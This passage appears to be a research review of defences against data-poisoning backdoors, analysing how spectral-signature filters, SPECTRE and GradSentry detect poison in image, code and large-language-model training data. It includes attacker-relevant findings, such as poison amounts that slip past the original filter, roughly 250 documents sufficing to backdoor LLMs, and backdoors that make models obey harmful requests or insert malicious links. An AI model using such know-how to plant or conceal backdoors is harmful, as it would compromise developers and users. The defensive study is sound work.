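|---|---|---|
| Six attacks below 90% | 113 of 1,500 (7.5%) | 13 of 3,000 (0.4%) |
| Twelve attacks above 90% | 3 of 3,000 (0.1%) | 6 of 6,000 (0.1%) |

In the six weaker attacks, doubling the share of poisoned images also raised the success rate before filtering, from 74–90% to 90–96%. The filter may therefore have improved because the models had learned the trigger better, and these tests can't separate that effect from the effect of having more poisoned images. In the other twelve attacks, the filter missed one poisoned image in a thousand at both rates. It had almost no room to improve, so those attacks don't show whether more poisoned data helps detection either.

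### Fewer than 250 images

Hayase and colleagues, who developed SPECTRE, tested smaller amounts of poison, which the original spectral filter is much more likely to miss. They added a single-pixel trigger to pictures of trucks and labelled them "deer". The table gives the attack success rate before and after each filter.

| Poisoned images | No filter | Original spectral filter | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
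| 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |

About 64 to 256 poisoned images were enough to install a backdoor but too few for the original filter to remove them. An attacker who expects that filter would aim for this range.

With 125 poisoned images, the attack worked better after filtering than before. Hayase and colleagues attribute this to the filter removing clean images and leaving the poisoned ones. But the filter removed fewer than 200 images, and chance may explain some of the increase. Two training runs on almost the same data can differ a lot when the model has only partly learned a backdoor.

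The failure with 250 images seems to contradict Tran and colleagues, whose filter worked well with that number. However, the attacks used different triggers and classes, and the filters may have used representations from different layers. The number of images the filter needs evidently depends on such details, so neither 250 nor 500 is a general threshold.

One of the clean-label attacks, which used adversarial perturbations, gives better evidence that the amount of poison itself affects detection. The attack succeeded 93% of the time with 250 poisoned images, 84% with 125 and 86% with 62. The original filter found all 250 images, but only one of the 125 and none of the 62. The backdoor was only a little weaker with fewer images, so weak learning can't explain the drop in detection. SPECTRE found every poisoned image in all three cases.

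The poison was still detectable, then, but the original filter measured the wrong direction, as in the two-dimensional example with 1% poison. Hayase and colleagues tested this by removing parts of SPECTRE. Here is how many poisoned images each version found in the single-pixel attack:

| Version of the filter | Of 500 | Of 250 | Of 125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rescaling | 471 | 131 | 0 |
| Rescaling by the covariance of the whole class | 471 | 203 | 51 |
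| Rescaling by an estimate of the clean covariance (SPECTRE) | 500 | 249 | 124 |

Recall falls from 94% to zero as the poison becomes rarer if the data isn't rescaled, but hardly changes if it is rescaled using a good estimate of how the clean images vary. Hayase and colleagues tested SPECTRE on six attacks with three amounts of poison. It missed 24 of 3,000 poisoned images, 10 of 1,500 and 6 of 750, or 0.7–0.8% each time. A strong link between recall and the amount of poison is therefore a weakness of particular filters rather than a general property of backdoors.

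SPECTRE can miss poisoned images whether there are few or many of them. With only 31 poisoned images in an attack that used two different pixels, it had to keep at least 85 directions of the data to find most of them. With 500 images in a different clean-label attack, it had to keep no more than 55. SPECTRE searches for the number itself because no fixed number worked for every attack. Keeping 20 directions gave a recall of zero in at least one attack, and keeping 100 gave 4% in another. Qi and colleagues' adaptive attacks also evaded SPECTRE, as long as they used little poison.

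Even the original filter doesn't always protect the model better when more of the data is poisoned. In one attack, each poisoned training image contained one of three pixels, and the attacker used all three together at test time. With 500 poisoned images, this attack still succeeded 97.0% of the time after filtering. It succeeded 36.7% of the time with 250 images and 34.8% with 125.

### Code models at 1%, 5% and 10%

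Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi tested static targets with 1% and 5% of the whole dataset poisoned, and dynamic targets with 5% and 10% poisoned. They conclude that their filter works better at higher poisoning rates, as it did on images. The table gives recall for the static targets when the filter used the context vectors.

| Model and data | Trigger | Attack success at 1%, before filtering | Recall at 1% | Recall at 5% |
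|---|---|---|---|---|
| code2seq, Java | Fixed | 93.6% | 64.5% | 96.9% |
| code2seq, Java | Grammatical | 94.6% | 34.2% | 96.0% |
| code2seq, Python | Fixed | 97.9% | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| code2seq, Python | Grammatical | 78.0% | 83.8% | 97.2% |
| Sequence model, Java | Fixed | 99.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Sequence model, Java | Grammatical | 97.2% | 0% | 100% |
| Sequence model, Python | Fixed | 97.8% | 56.6% | 100% |
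| Sequence model, Python | Grammatical | 96.9% | 35.7% | 99.9% |

These results are stronger evidence than the image results because the models had already learned most of the backdoors at the lower poisoning rate. Seven of the eight attacks succeeded more than 93% of the time at that rate, but the filter still missed most or all of the poison in several of those seven.

Recall rose in 28 of the 32 comparisons between a lower and a higher poisoning rate, including those for the encoder output and the dynamic targets. It stayed the same in two and fell in two. The filter's budget also grew with the poisoning rate, so not all of these increases mean that it got better at finding poison. A filter that picked methods at random would have a recall of 1.5% at the lowest rate, 7.5% at 5% and 15% at 10%. On code2seq with Python and a fixed trigger, the encoder output's recall rose from 0.4% to 4.5%,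 but was worse than chance both times.

The choice of representation could matter more than the poisoning rate. On the Java sequence model with a fixed trigger and 1% of the data poisoned, detection using the context vectors found none of the poisoned examples, while detection using the encoder output found 99.6% of them.

### Counting what the filter leaves

The next model trains on the poisoned examples that the filter misses, so their number matters as well as their share. If the attacker plants $m$ examples and the filter has recall $r$, the number left is

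$$(1-r)\,m.$$

In the Java dataset, poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10% correspond to about 4,950, 25,800 and 54,400 poisoned methods. The next table uses these totals to estimate how many poisoned methods remained after Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi filtered code2seq's training data with the context vectors.

| Target and trigger | Share of dataset poisoned | Recall | Poisoned methods left | Success after filtering |
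|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, fixed | 1% | 64.5% | about 1,760 | 88.6% |
| Static, fixed | 5% | 96.9% | about 800 | 2.2% |
| Static, grammatical | 1% | 34.2% | about 3,250 | 92.8% |
| Static, grammatical | 5% | 96.0% | about 1,030 | 31.6% |
| Dynamic, fixed | 5% | 96.7% | about 850 | 2.9% |
| Dynamic, fixed | 10% | 97.7% | about 1,250 | 20.3% |
| Dynamic, grammatical | 5% | 93.0% | about 1,800 | 2.9% |
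| Dynamic, grammatical | 10% | 97.6% | about 1,310 | 0.1% |

Recall rose with the poisoning rate in all four attacks. The attack success rate after filtering fell in three of them and rose in the one with a dynamic target and a fixed trigger. That was also the only attack in which more poisoned methods remained after filtering at the higher poisoning rate. Going from 5% to 10% poison multiplies the number of poisoned methods by 2.1, so fewer remain only if the share that the filter misses falls by a larger factor. In this attack, that share fell from 3.3% to 2.3%, a factor of 1.4.

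Within each attack, the number of poisoned methods left in the training data predicts whether the success rate rises or falls, but it doesn't predict how success rates compare across attacks. With about 1,250 methods containing the fixed trigger, a dynamic backdoor still worked a fifth of the time, while about 1,310 with grammatical triggers had almost no effect. The fixed trigger may be easier to learn from a few examples, or the two training runs may have differed by chance.

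The filtered models also show roughly how little poison is enough. In the static attack with a fixed trigger and a 1% poisoning rate, about 1,760 poisoned methods remained after filtering, and the attack still succeeded 88.6% of the time. With the Python sequence model in the same setting, about 1,790 remained and the attack succeeded 98.7% of the time. So poisoning 0.4% of the dataset can create a backdoor that works nearly every time, and this is less than half the lowest rate that Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi planted.

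Suppose that a backdoor survives in the Java data whenever more than 1,000 poisoned methods remain. A filter would then need a recall of 80% at 1% poison, 96% at 5% and 98% at 10%. A larger attack makes the poison easier to find but also requires a better filter, and which effect is larger depends on the case. (In experiments on pretraining language models, too, the number of poisoned documents seems to matter more than their share of the data.)

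### The opposite result with a fixed budget

Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) found in *Signature in Code Backdoor Detection, how far are we?* that the spectral filter often worked best at the lowest poisoning rate. (This is the original title of their comparison of recall and negative predictive value, which they revised in 2026.) They poisoned Python functions in a dataset for describing code, using three kinds of trigger: fixed dead code, grammatical dead code and AFRAIDOOR's renamed variables. They tested each trigger at three rates with 28 versions of the filter, for a total of 252 settings. The versions combined seven values of $k$ between 1 and 50, representations from CodeBERT or CodeT5, and a budget of 10% or 15% of the data.

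| | 1% poison | 5% poison | 10% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget divided by the amount of poison | 10 or 15 | 2 or 3 | 1 or 1.5 |
| Average success after filtering, $k$ of 10 or more | 10.8% | 82.2% | 91.7% |
| Success after filtering with a small $k$ | mostly 100% ($k$ below 10) | 39–58% on average ($k=3$) | 71–74% on average ($k=2$) |

The budget explains much of this. At 1% poison, the filter could discard ten or fifteen examples for every poisoned one, so even a mediocre ranking would catch most of the poison. At 10% poison with a 10% budget, it could remove all the poison only if it never discarded a clean example. Le and colleagues had a sensible reason to fix the budgets, since a real defender doesn't know the poisoning rate, but fixed budgets make the lowest rate much easier for the filter than the usual budget of 1.5 times the poison.

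The small number of test inputs is another reason for caution. Le and colleagues don't report this number, but their percentages imply it. At 5% poisoning, the results are consistent with 57 triggered inputs for fixed triggers (28.07% is 16 of 57) and 70 for grammatical triggers. At 10%, they are consistent with about 95 to 102. At 1%, the results for a later test on Qwen2.5-Coder are all multiples of one eighth, which suggests only about eight inputs. If so, the reported drop from 25% to 12.5% for renamed variables is a drop from two successes to one.

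A success rate of zero on eight inputs also doesn't rule out a working backdoor, since one that worked 30% of the time would fail on all eight about 6% of the time. Still, the 10.8% in the table is an average over 48 settings, and the gap between that and 82.2% is far too large to be explained by small samples.

Le and colleagues, like Yang and colleagues, filtered the test inputs as well as the training data before counting successes. The number of test inputs rises roughly in line with the poisoning rate, so triggers were apparently about as common in the test data as in the training data. If so, the generous budget at 1% helped the defender filter both.

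### One filter, two budgets

An invented example can isolate the effect of the budget. Suppose the outlier scores of clean examples follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of poisoned examples have the same standard deviation and a mean of 3, whatever the poisoning rate. The filter discards the highest-scoring examples from a dataset of 100,000.

| Poisoned share | Recall, budget 1.5 times the poison | Poisoned examples left | Recall, budget 10% of the data | Poisoned examples left |
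|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72% | 280 | 95% | 48 |
| 5% | 88% | 620 | 92% | 390 |
| 10% | 93% | 700 | 82% | 1,750 |

As the amount of poison increases, recall rises if the removal budget grows with it, as in Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's experiments, but falls if the budget is fixed. This happens even though the poison is equally distinct from the clean data in every row. The number of poisoned examples left grows in both cases, so by that measure the larger attack is always worse for the defender.

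A change of budget can't explain all the results of the real experiments. On the Java sequence model, detection using the context vectors found none of the poison at a 1% poisoning rate and all of it at 5%, a much larger change than any in the example. The ranking itself must have improved, probably because the poison had become common enough to affect the leading directions of variance.

### More directions for rarer poison

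In Le and colleagues' tests, the best number of singular vectors, $k$, depended on the poisoning rate. At 1% poison, a $k$ of 15 or more usually stopped the attack completely, while a $k$ below 10 mostly left it with a 100% success rate. At 5% and 10%, two or three vectors worked best. This pattern fits the theory of the filter, since rare poison may appear only in a later vector, and unneeded vectors add ordinary variation to the scores.

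Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi also found that raising $k$ above 1 helped most at low poisoning rates, and SPECTRE had to keep more directions when there were fewer poisoned images. It is less certain that extra directions do harm at higher rates. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi used $k=10$ throughout and still found at least 96% of the static-target poison at a 5% rate with the context vectors. Their models were smaller and not pretrained, which may be why the extra directions did no harm.

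The pattern changes after SPECTRE rescales the data. Rescaling moves rare poison into the top direction, so in the three-pixel attack with 62 poisoned images, scoring by that direction alone missed five, while weighting all directions equally missed 22. In the single-pixel attack with 500 poisoned images, the top direction alone missed 118 and equal weighting missed three.

Le and colleagues compared their best version of the filter for each attack with the version they describe as usual, which has $k=10$.

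| Trigger | Share of dataset poisoned | Success after filtering, usual setting | Success after filtering, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 5% | 98.3% | 28.1% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42.1% |
| Grammatical | 5% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Grammatical | 10% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Renamed variables | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Renamed variables | 10% | 39.0% | 13.7% |

At 1% poison, both settings reduced all three attacks to zero. Le and colleagues report that the usual setting was suboptimal in six of nine cases, with an average difference of 41.67 percentage points. That average is correct only if the six include a case where both settings gave zero, so the best setting had a lower success rate than the usual one in only five. They also picked the best setting after seeing the results for all 28 settings, which no defender could do. The large differences would probably remain in a fairer comparison, but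 the gain from choosing a good $k$ in advance would be smaller.

CodeBERT's representations worked better for both kinds of dead code, and CodeT5's for renamed variables. With fixed triggers at 10% poison, the best result was 42% with CodeBERT and 100% with CodeT5. Le and colleagues also compared the poisoned functions that the filter missed with those it caught. With CodeBERT at 5% poison, the missed functions were longer, at 164 tokens on average compared with 126. With CodeT5 they were shorter, at 44 compared with 59, so length alone doesn't explain the misses.

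The result at 1% didn't carry over well to the newer Qwen2.5-Coder. Even with $k=50$, the attack with grammatical triggers succeeded 50% of the time after filtering, and the attack with fixed triggers succeeded 100% of the time. With fixed triggers, the kept data was 99.918% clean, so about 80 poisoned functions in every 100,000 were apparently enough for the attack to work. That purity implies a recall of roughly 93% if the budget was 10% or 15%.

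### Can recall stand in for retraining?

Le and colleagues recommend using negative predictive value rather than recall as a substitute for retraining the model. Based on their correlations at each poisoning rate, recall looks useless for all but the smallest attacks.

| Rank correlation with the filter's true effect | 1% poison | 5% poison | 10% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.86 | −0.05 | 0.01 |
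| Negative predictive value | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The definitions of the two measures can explain almost none of the gap at 5% and 10%, because the measures must agree on which of two settings is better when the amount of poison and the budget are both fixed. The amount of poison should be constant at each rate, and the two budgets change the size of the kept data by only about 6%. The measures can therefore disagree only when the shares of poison missed are within 6% of each other, and negative predictive value would then favour the 10% budget. But attack success after filtering was on average about 24% lower with the 15% budget, so these disagreements should make negative predictive value a worse guide than recall, not a better one.

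Something else must have caused the gap, perhaps a difference in how Le and colleagues calculated the two measures. Negative predictive value is still useful for comparing attacks of different sizes, but these correlations aren't a good reason to abandon recall when choosing between settings on one dataset.

### When the poison outnumbers the clean examples

At very high poisoning rates, the filters must fail because the poisoned examples are no longer a minority of their class. If a class has $n$ clean and $m$ poisoned examples, the poisoned group's mean is $n/m$ times as far from the class mean as the clean group's. Once $m$ exceeds $n$, the clean group is farther away, so the spectral filter tends to discard clean examples first.

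How soon this happens depends on the number of classes. With $C$ equally large classes and one target, an attacker who adds examples needs to poison $1/(C+1)$ of the final dataset to match the clean examples of the target class:

| Data | Poisoned share of the dataset at which the two groups are equal |
|---|---|
| Ten image classes, as in CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Four news topics | 20% |
| Positive and negative reviews | 33% |
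| Code ranked as a single group | 50% |

The filter becomes less effective well before that point. If 5% of the whole CIFAR-10 dataset is poison, $n/m$ is 1.9, and the typical squared score of a poisoned image is only about four times that of a clean one. This may be why the spectral filter did worse at 5% than at 1.5% in Khaddaj and colleagues' tests with wrong labels. The filter can tolerate a larger share of poison in code because it ranks the whole dataset together. In the CoProtector experiment, a third of the final data was poison and the filter still found 94.5% of it, but it had to discard half of the data.

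SPECTRE has the same limit, because it can estimate the clean covariance only if most of the class is clean. A filter such as DAN avoids this limit because it measures distance from trusted examples.

These turning points also affect how to interpret the tests on text. He and colleagues tested poisoning rates of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% but concentrated on 20%, in line with earlier work on text attacks. With four news topics, 20% is close to the point at which a filter can no longer tell which group is the minority. A filter's failure at that rate is therefore poor evidence of how it would do against a smaller attack, and success doesn't guarantee that it would find rare poison.

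He and colleagues say that their filter, SEEP, also protects models at low poisoning rates, where they found rival methods inadequate. However, its seeds are always 1% of the data, a share they chose with their 1% tests in mind. If only 0.3% of the data were poisoned, as in one of Li and colleagues' attacks on film reviews, at least 70% of the seeds would be clean, and the search for neighbours would spread from those clean examples too.

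### Choosing a budget without knowing the rate

A defender who discards too little data can't make up for it with a better ranking. Someone who expects 1% poison and discards 1.5% of the data will catch at most 30% of the poison if the true rate is 5%. Discarding too much removes clean data, which may be acceptable. In Le and colleagues' tests, discarding 10% or 15% of the functions changed the descriptions' BLEU score, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference text, by about one point or less with the best settings. The loss was larger for Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's sequence model on Python. After they discarded 15% of its data, its F1 score for predicting names was 23.4–24.9, compared with 26.7 for a model trained on clean data.

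Le and colleagues suggest a way to estimate whether the poisoning rate is high or low before choosing $k$. If a developer splits one poisoned dataset into training and test data, the test data also contains triggers. A backdoored model reproduces the attacker's sentence almost perfectly on the examples that contain them, which makes its test score misleadingly high. A model trained on clean data scored 17.5, while models with grammatical triggers scored 18.0 at 1% poison, 21.5 at 5% and 25.6 at 10%.

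A weighted average nearly reproduces these figures. If the model scores 17.5 on clean functions and 100 on triggered ones, a test set with 5% triggers should average 21.6, and one with 10% should average 25.8. The method therefore depends on knowing what a clean model would score, and on the attacker using the same target every time. If the same target sentence appeared in 5% of the data, a search for repeated descriptions would also reveal the attack. At 1%, the rise of half a point is no larger than the differences between the models' scores on clean test data, which ranged from 16.9 to 17.4. The method can warn of a large attack, but a normal score doesn't show that the data is clean.

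A defender could also run the filter once with a small $k$ and once with a large one, and discard everything that either run flags. That would cover both common and rare poison, but could discard up to twice as much data as a single run. Le and colleagues tested each value of $k$ separately, so their results don't show how well the combination would work.

The attacker chooses the poisoning rate and may know which filter to expect. An attacker using single-pixel triggers against the original spectral filter would do better with 125 to 250 poisoned images than with 500. If a filter always discards 10% of the data, an attacker who can plant enough examples would do better to poison more than 10%. Testing a filter at only one rate reveals neither weakness. A more useful test would start with the smallest amount of poison that installs the backdoor, increase it in steps, and report the highest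 attack success rate after filtering at any step.

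## What changes for large language models that generate text and code?

Most of the models in these tests learned one narrow task from a few hundred thousand examples or fewer. A large language model (LLM) first learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text and code, a stage called pretraining. Developers then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of instructions and answers. An attacker can poison the data for either stage, and the filters are harder to use on both datasets.

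### What the filters lose

The original filters compare examples that share a label, but a pretraining document has no label and the answer to an instruction can be any text. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, a 2026 preprint, similarly notes that filters that look for words correlated with a label only work on classification data. A defender can still rank all the examples together, as researchers did with code. But a pretraining dataset contains recipes, contracts and Python files, so the directions of greatest variance will mostly reflect differences between kinds of document.

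The attacker's target may also be hard to define. In most of the attacks on code models, every poisoned example had the same output, such as one false description. An LLM's hidden behaviour could instead be switching to another language, answering harmful requests, or choosing outdated encryption. The poisoned examples would then have no common output to search for. A defender could group the data by some property, such as whether a program encrypts something, and run a filter within each group. But the defender would have to guess which property matters to the attacker.

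Computing time is another obstacle, because the spectral filter requires training the model twice. Le and colleagues ran 252 tests on fairly small code models, which took 1,260 hours on A100 graphics processors. Pretraining an LLM again even once to check whether a filter worked would rarely be practical.

### About 250 documents at every size

Researchers used to describe attacks on pretraining by the share of the data the attacker controls, which suggests that larger datasets are safer. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by pretraining models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of data was 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

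They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the standard amount of data. They ran each combination three times, which produced 72 models.

The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a short trigger string. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. Souly and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

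With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents weren't enough. The backdoor also developed at a similar pace in small and large models when measured by the number of poisoned documents they had trained on.

A second set of experiments used a less destructive backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. The success rate again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The attack was less efficient when many of these examples were in the same batch, the group of examples used for one update of the model. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

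Fine-tuning gave similar results. One backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. The attack success rate of a language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo passed 80% with 50–90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

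The number isn't completely constant. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5-turbo results, where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ the number of poisoned examples:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}.$$

According to this formula, increasing the data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success by only about a sixth. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same results. The training settings mattered far more. Changing the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

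### What these experiments leave open

Souly and colleagues didn't show that a backdoor from pretraining would survive the safety training of a real product, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive. In their own small tests, 100 corrective examples cut the success rate of the GPT-3.5-turbo backdoor to below 30%, and similar training almost eliminated the one in Pythia. But the examples were German questions with English answers, which directly oppose the hidden behaviour, and a developer who didn't know about the backdoor would have no reason to write them.

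Souly and colleagues also tested only a few simple behaviours. An attack on an AI agent, for example, might require the model to carry out a series of harmful actions in a particular context, and they leave open whether this would need more poisoned data.

The experiments measured how easily models learn a backdoor, with no attempt to filter out the poisoned documents. A perplexity check would easily find a document that ends in hundreds of random tokens, and a language identifier could probably find text that switches to German halfway through. The result is more worrying if backdoors that use ordinary-looking poisoned documents need a similar number of them.

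### What a fixed number means as a rate

If the attacker needs a fixed number of documents, the poisoning rate falls as the dataset grows. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table shows what share of each standard dataset these 250 documents make up, and how many such documents would make up 1% of it.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share from 250 documents | Documents needed for 1% |
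|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 71,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 240,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 830,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 1.5 million |

A test with 1% poison on the largest dataset would therefore use about 6,000 times as much poison as the attacker needs. If 250 poisoned documents were still enough for a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, they would make up 0.000004% of it, although that dataset is far larger than any Souly and colleagues tested.

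We can infer little about such low rates from filter results at 1–10%, because the spectral signature almost disappears when poison is that rare. The variance that the poison adds is roughly proportional to its share $\varepsilon$ of the examples and to the square of its distance from the clean data. If clean and poisoned documents are about equally long, so that shares of tokens and of documents are similar, going from 1% to 0.00016% reduces the added variance by a factor of about 6,000. The poison would have to be nearly 80 times as far away to make up for this. The distance required by Tran and colleagues' lemma rises from 24.5 to about 1,900 standard deviations.

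Rescaling the data, as SPECTRE does, helps in theory, because the distance its theorem requires grows only about 1.7-fold over the same range. But the theorem also requires on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^3$ examples, which is more than $10^{17}$ even in one dimension, while the whole dataset would contain only about 150 million documents.

The defender's task is easier in one respect, because a filter may not have to catch every poisoned document. The gibberish attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, so if an attacker planted 250, removing 150 of them might be enough, a recall of 60%. The filter could also remove many clean documents by mistake, because discarding 1% of a pretraining dataset probably does little harm. The usual limit of removing 1.5 times as many documents as were poisoned would probably be stricter than necessary, since it allows only 375 removals out of 150 million.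 But the attacker can plant more. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the filter would have to remove 2,400, a recall of 96%.

A small model might make the filter practical. Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so training a 600-million-parameter model on all 260 billion tokens would take about 5% as much compute as training the 13-billion-parameter one. Training on a sample of the data to save more compute wouldn't work, because a sample of 12 billion tokens would contain about 12 of the 250 poisoned documents, too few for the small model to learn the backdoor and amplify the trigger. It is uncertain whether the small model would learn the backdoor even from all the data, since Souly and colleagues never trained a model of that size on more than 24 billion tokens.

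### Twenty functions in 300,000

The spectral filter did badly in a direct test on code when very little of the training data was poisoned. In *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models to describe Java functions. (This is not the Wang team that analysed SPECTRE.) Their triggers were fixed dead code, grammatical dead code, and a different snippet written by a language model for each function, which the attacker hid in a comment.

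With 8 poisoned functions among 10,000, all three triggers succeeded more than 90% of the time on CodeT5+. With 20 among 300,000, the fixed trigger succeeded 82.9% of the time on CodeT5 and 61.1% on CodeT5+. Half of the repositories in the dataset contributed at least 20 functions, so compromising one repository could be enough for an attacker.

The filter found none of the poisoned functions in either dataset. The usual method clearly failed, but this doesn't show that the poison was impossible to detect. The filter could discard only 1.5 times as many functions as were poisoned, which meant 12 from the first dataset and 30 from the second. The eight poisoned functions in the first dataset could all have ranked in the top 1% and still been missed if 12 clean ones ranked higher. Wang and colleagues also used only one singular vector, although results at higher poisoning rates suggest that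 rare poison needs more. A fairer test would have discarded 1% of the data and tried several values of $k$, the number of singular vectors.

They add that the filter is impractical on the larger dataset because the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of examples. That growth seems to come from their implementation. The filter can work from the covariance matrix, whose size depends only on the length of the vectors, and the computation needed to build that matrix grows in proportion to the number of examples.

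The attack results also qualify the idea that a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough. When Wang and colleagues used the complete training set of 454,451 functions, the fixed trigger's success rate with 20 poisoned functions fell to 2–3%. On the third model, PLBART, 8 poisoned functions among 10,000 gave the fixed trigger a success rate of 89.1%, but 20 among 100,000 had no effect. The amount of clean data clearly mattered here, perhaps because 20 examples were close to the minimum needed. In the dataset of 10,000, adding about six poisoned functions usually raised the success rate from zero to over 80%.

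Training with one example per batch and ten passes through the data also helped these attacks succeed. At a 0.1% poisoning rate, the average success rate was over 80% with a batch size of 1 but under 5% with a batch size of 32. A developer who trains with larger batches would probably be much safer from 20 poisoned functions.

### The spectral filter on Qwen2.5-Coder

Le and colleagues compared the usual 10 singular vectors with 50 on the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, which generates text and code one token at a time. In their test, 1% of the data was poisoned. The table shows how much poison was left in the kept data and the attack success rate after filtering.

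| Trigger | Poisoned per 100,000 kept, $k=10$ | Poisoned per 100,000 kept, $k=50$ | Success, $k=10$ | Success, $k=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 92 | 82 | 100% | 100% |
| Grammatical | 43 | 43 | 100% | 50% |
| Renamed variables | 45 | 44 | 25% | 12.5% |

The larger $k$ removed almost no additional poison for the last two triggers, though Le and colleagues describe it as a significant improvement for both. Better detection is therefore unlikely to explain the lower success rates. The filter may have missed different functions at the two values of $k$, or the results may have differed by chance, since there were apparently only about eight triggered inputs.

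The choice of $k=50$ also assumed that the defender knew the poisoning rate. Qwen2.5-Coder can generate any text, but the target was the same sentence every time, as in the tests on older models. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about backdoors that change a style or a coding habit.

### Can a filter use the loss instead?

A filter that uses the model's loss doesn't need classes, because every task has a loss. Gao and colleagues give this as a reason why Telltale, their filter based on how each example's loss changes during training, should work beyond classification. They also call it the only known filter for training data that does so, which is too strong, because Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi had already used the spectral filter on models that generate method names. Gao and colleagues' own example is regression, in which a model predicts a number, a much simpler task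 than generating text.

Telltale would also be hard to use in pretraining. It needs each example's loss at many points in training, mostly after training has levelled off, but an LLM may see a pretraining document only once. A developer could save copies of the model during training and measure every document's loss on each copy, but this would require many extra passes through the data.

### Gradients from a single example

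A 2026 preprint describes a filter that scores each fine-tuning example on its own. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, use the gradient, which describes how the model's parameters would have to change to fit an example better. They compute it for the last layer, where the model turns its internal vectors into predictions of the next token. For a text with $T$ predicted tokens, the gradient is the matrix

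$$G=\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t-e_t)\,h_t^\top.$$

Here $h_t$ is the internal vector at position $t$, $p_t$ contains the predicted probabilities of all possible tokens, and $e_t$ has a 1 for the correct token and zeros elsewhere. The filter takes part of this matrix, finds its 16 largest singular values and divides each by their sum, which gives the shares $q_1,\dots,q_{16}$. The score is their normalised entropy:

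$$H=-\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16}q_j\log q_j.$$

The score is 0 if a single direction dominates the gradient and 1 if the gradient is spread evenly over 16 directions. Zhao and colleagues expect poisoned examples to score higher because they must both preserve the ordinary task and teach the backdoor. The filter uses a gap between low and high scores as its threshold. If there is no clear gap, it discards everything above 0.7.

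Zhao and colleagues tested the filter on Llama-2-7B with four question-and-answer datasets, each 10% poisoned. The triggers were rare words, an inserted sentence, words in several parts of the prompt, and a biblical style. Each was meant to make the model add an invitation to click on a malicious link. They compared the filter with CUBE, which clusters representations, and with GraCeFul, an earlier method that clusters gradients.

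| Filter | Recall | F1 score | Highest success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUBE | 98–100% | 31–71% | 0% |
| GraCeFul | 89–100% | 94–100% | 0.3% |
| GradSentry | 100% | 70–100% | 0% |

All three filters stopped essentially every attack, so they differ mainly in how much clean data they discarded. Judging by the F1 scores, CUBE discarded between about 9% and 48% of it. GradSentry discarded roughly 9% on one dataset and less than 1% on the other three.

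GradSentry had a clearer advantage when Zhao and colleagues varied the poisoning rate. Its recall was 100% at every rate from 1% to 90%, while the other two methods' F1 scores fell to 50% or less when most of the data was poisoned. An example's score doesn't depend on how many others are poisoned, so in principle GradSentry could also find very rare poison.

But the score may partly measure the length of the answer. A sum over $T$ tokens can't have more than $T$ non-zero singular values, so $H$ is at most $\log T/\log 16$ for an answer of up to 16 tokens. If the loss covers only the answer, as is common in fine-tuning, no answer of six tokens or fewer can score above 0.65, which is below the filter's default threshold. Answers to factual questions are often that short, and the attack makes them longer by adding a clause with a link. The filter might do much worse on instructions or code,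 where clean answers often have hundreds of tokens. A test with clean and poisoned answers of the same length would show whether the filter detects more than length.

Zhao and colleagues say the method needs further study before anyone applies it to pretraining. At 20–50 milliseconds per example, scoring 150 million documents would take one to three months on a single machine, and longer if the documents are longer than these questions and answers. A company that can pretrain an LLM can probably afford that.

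### Poison that looks like ordinary data

Two other 2026 preprints report much weaker results. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests detectors against an attack that aims to extract private data from the finished model. The test mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones from a set of mathematics problems, a poisoning rate of 1.9%. Each of three detectors of unusual text was run on the instructions, the answers and the two together. Most combinations of detector and text found no poison, and the best had an F1 score of 0.378, compared with 0.04 for flagging every example.

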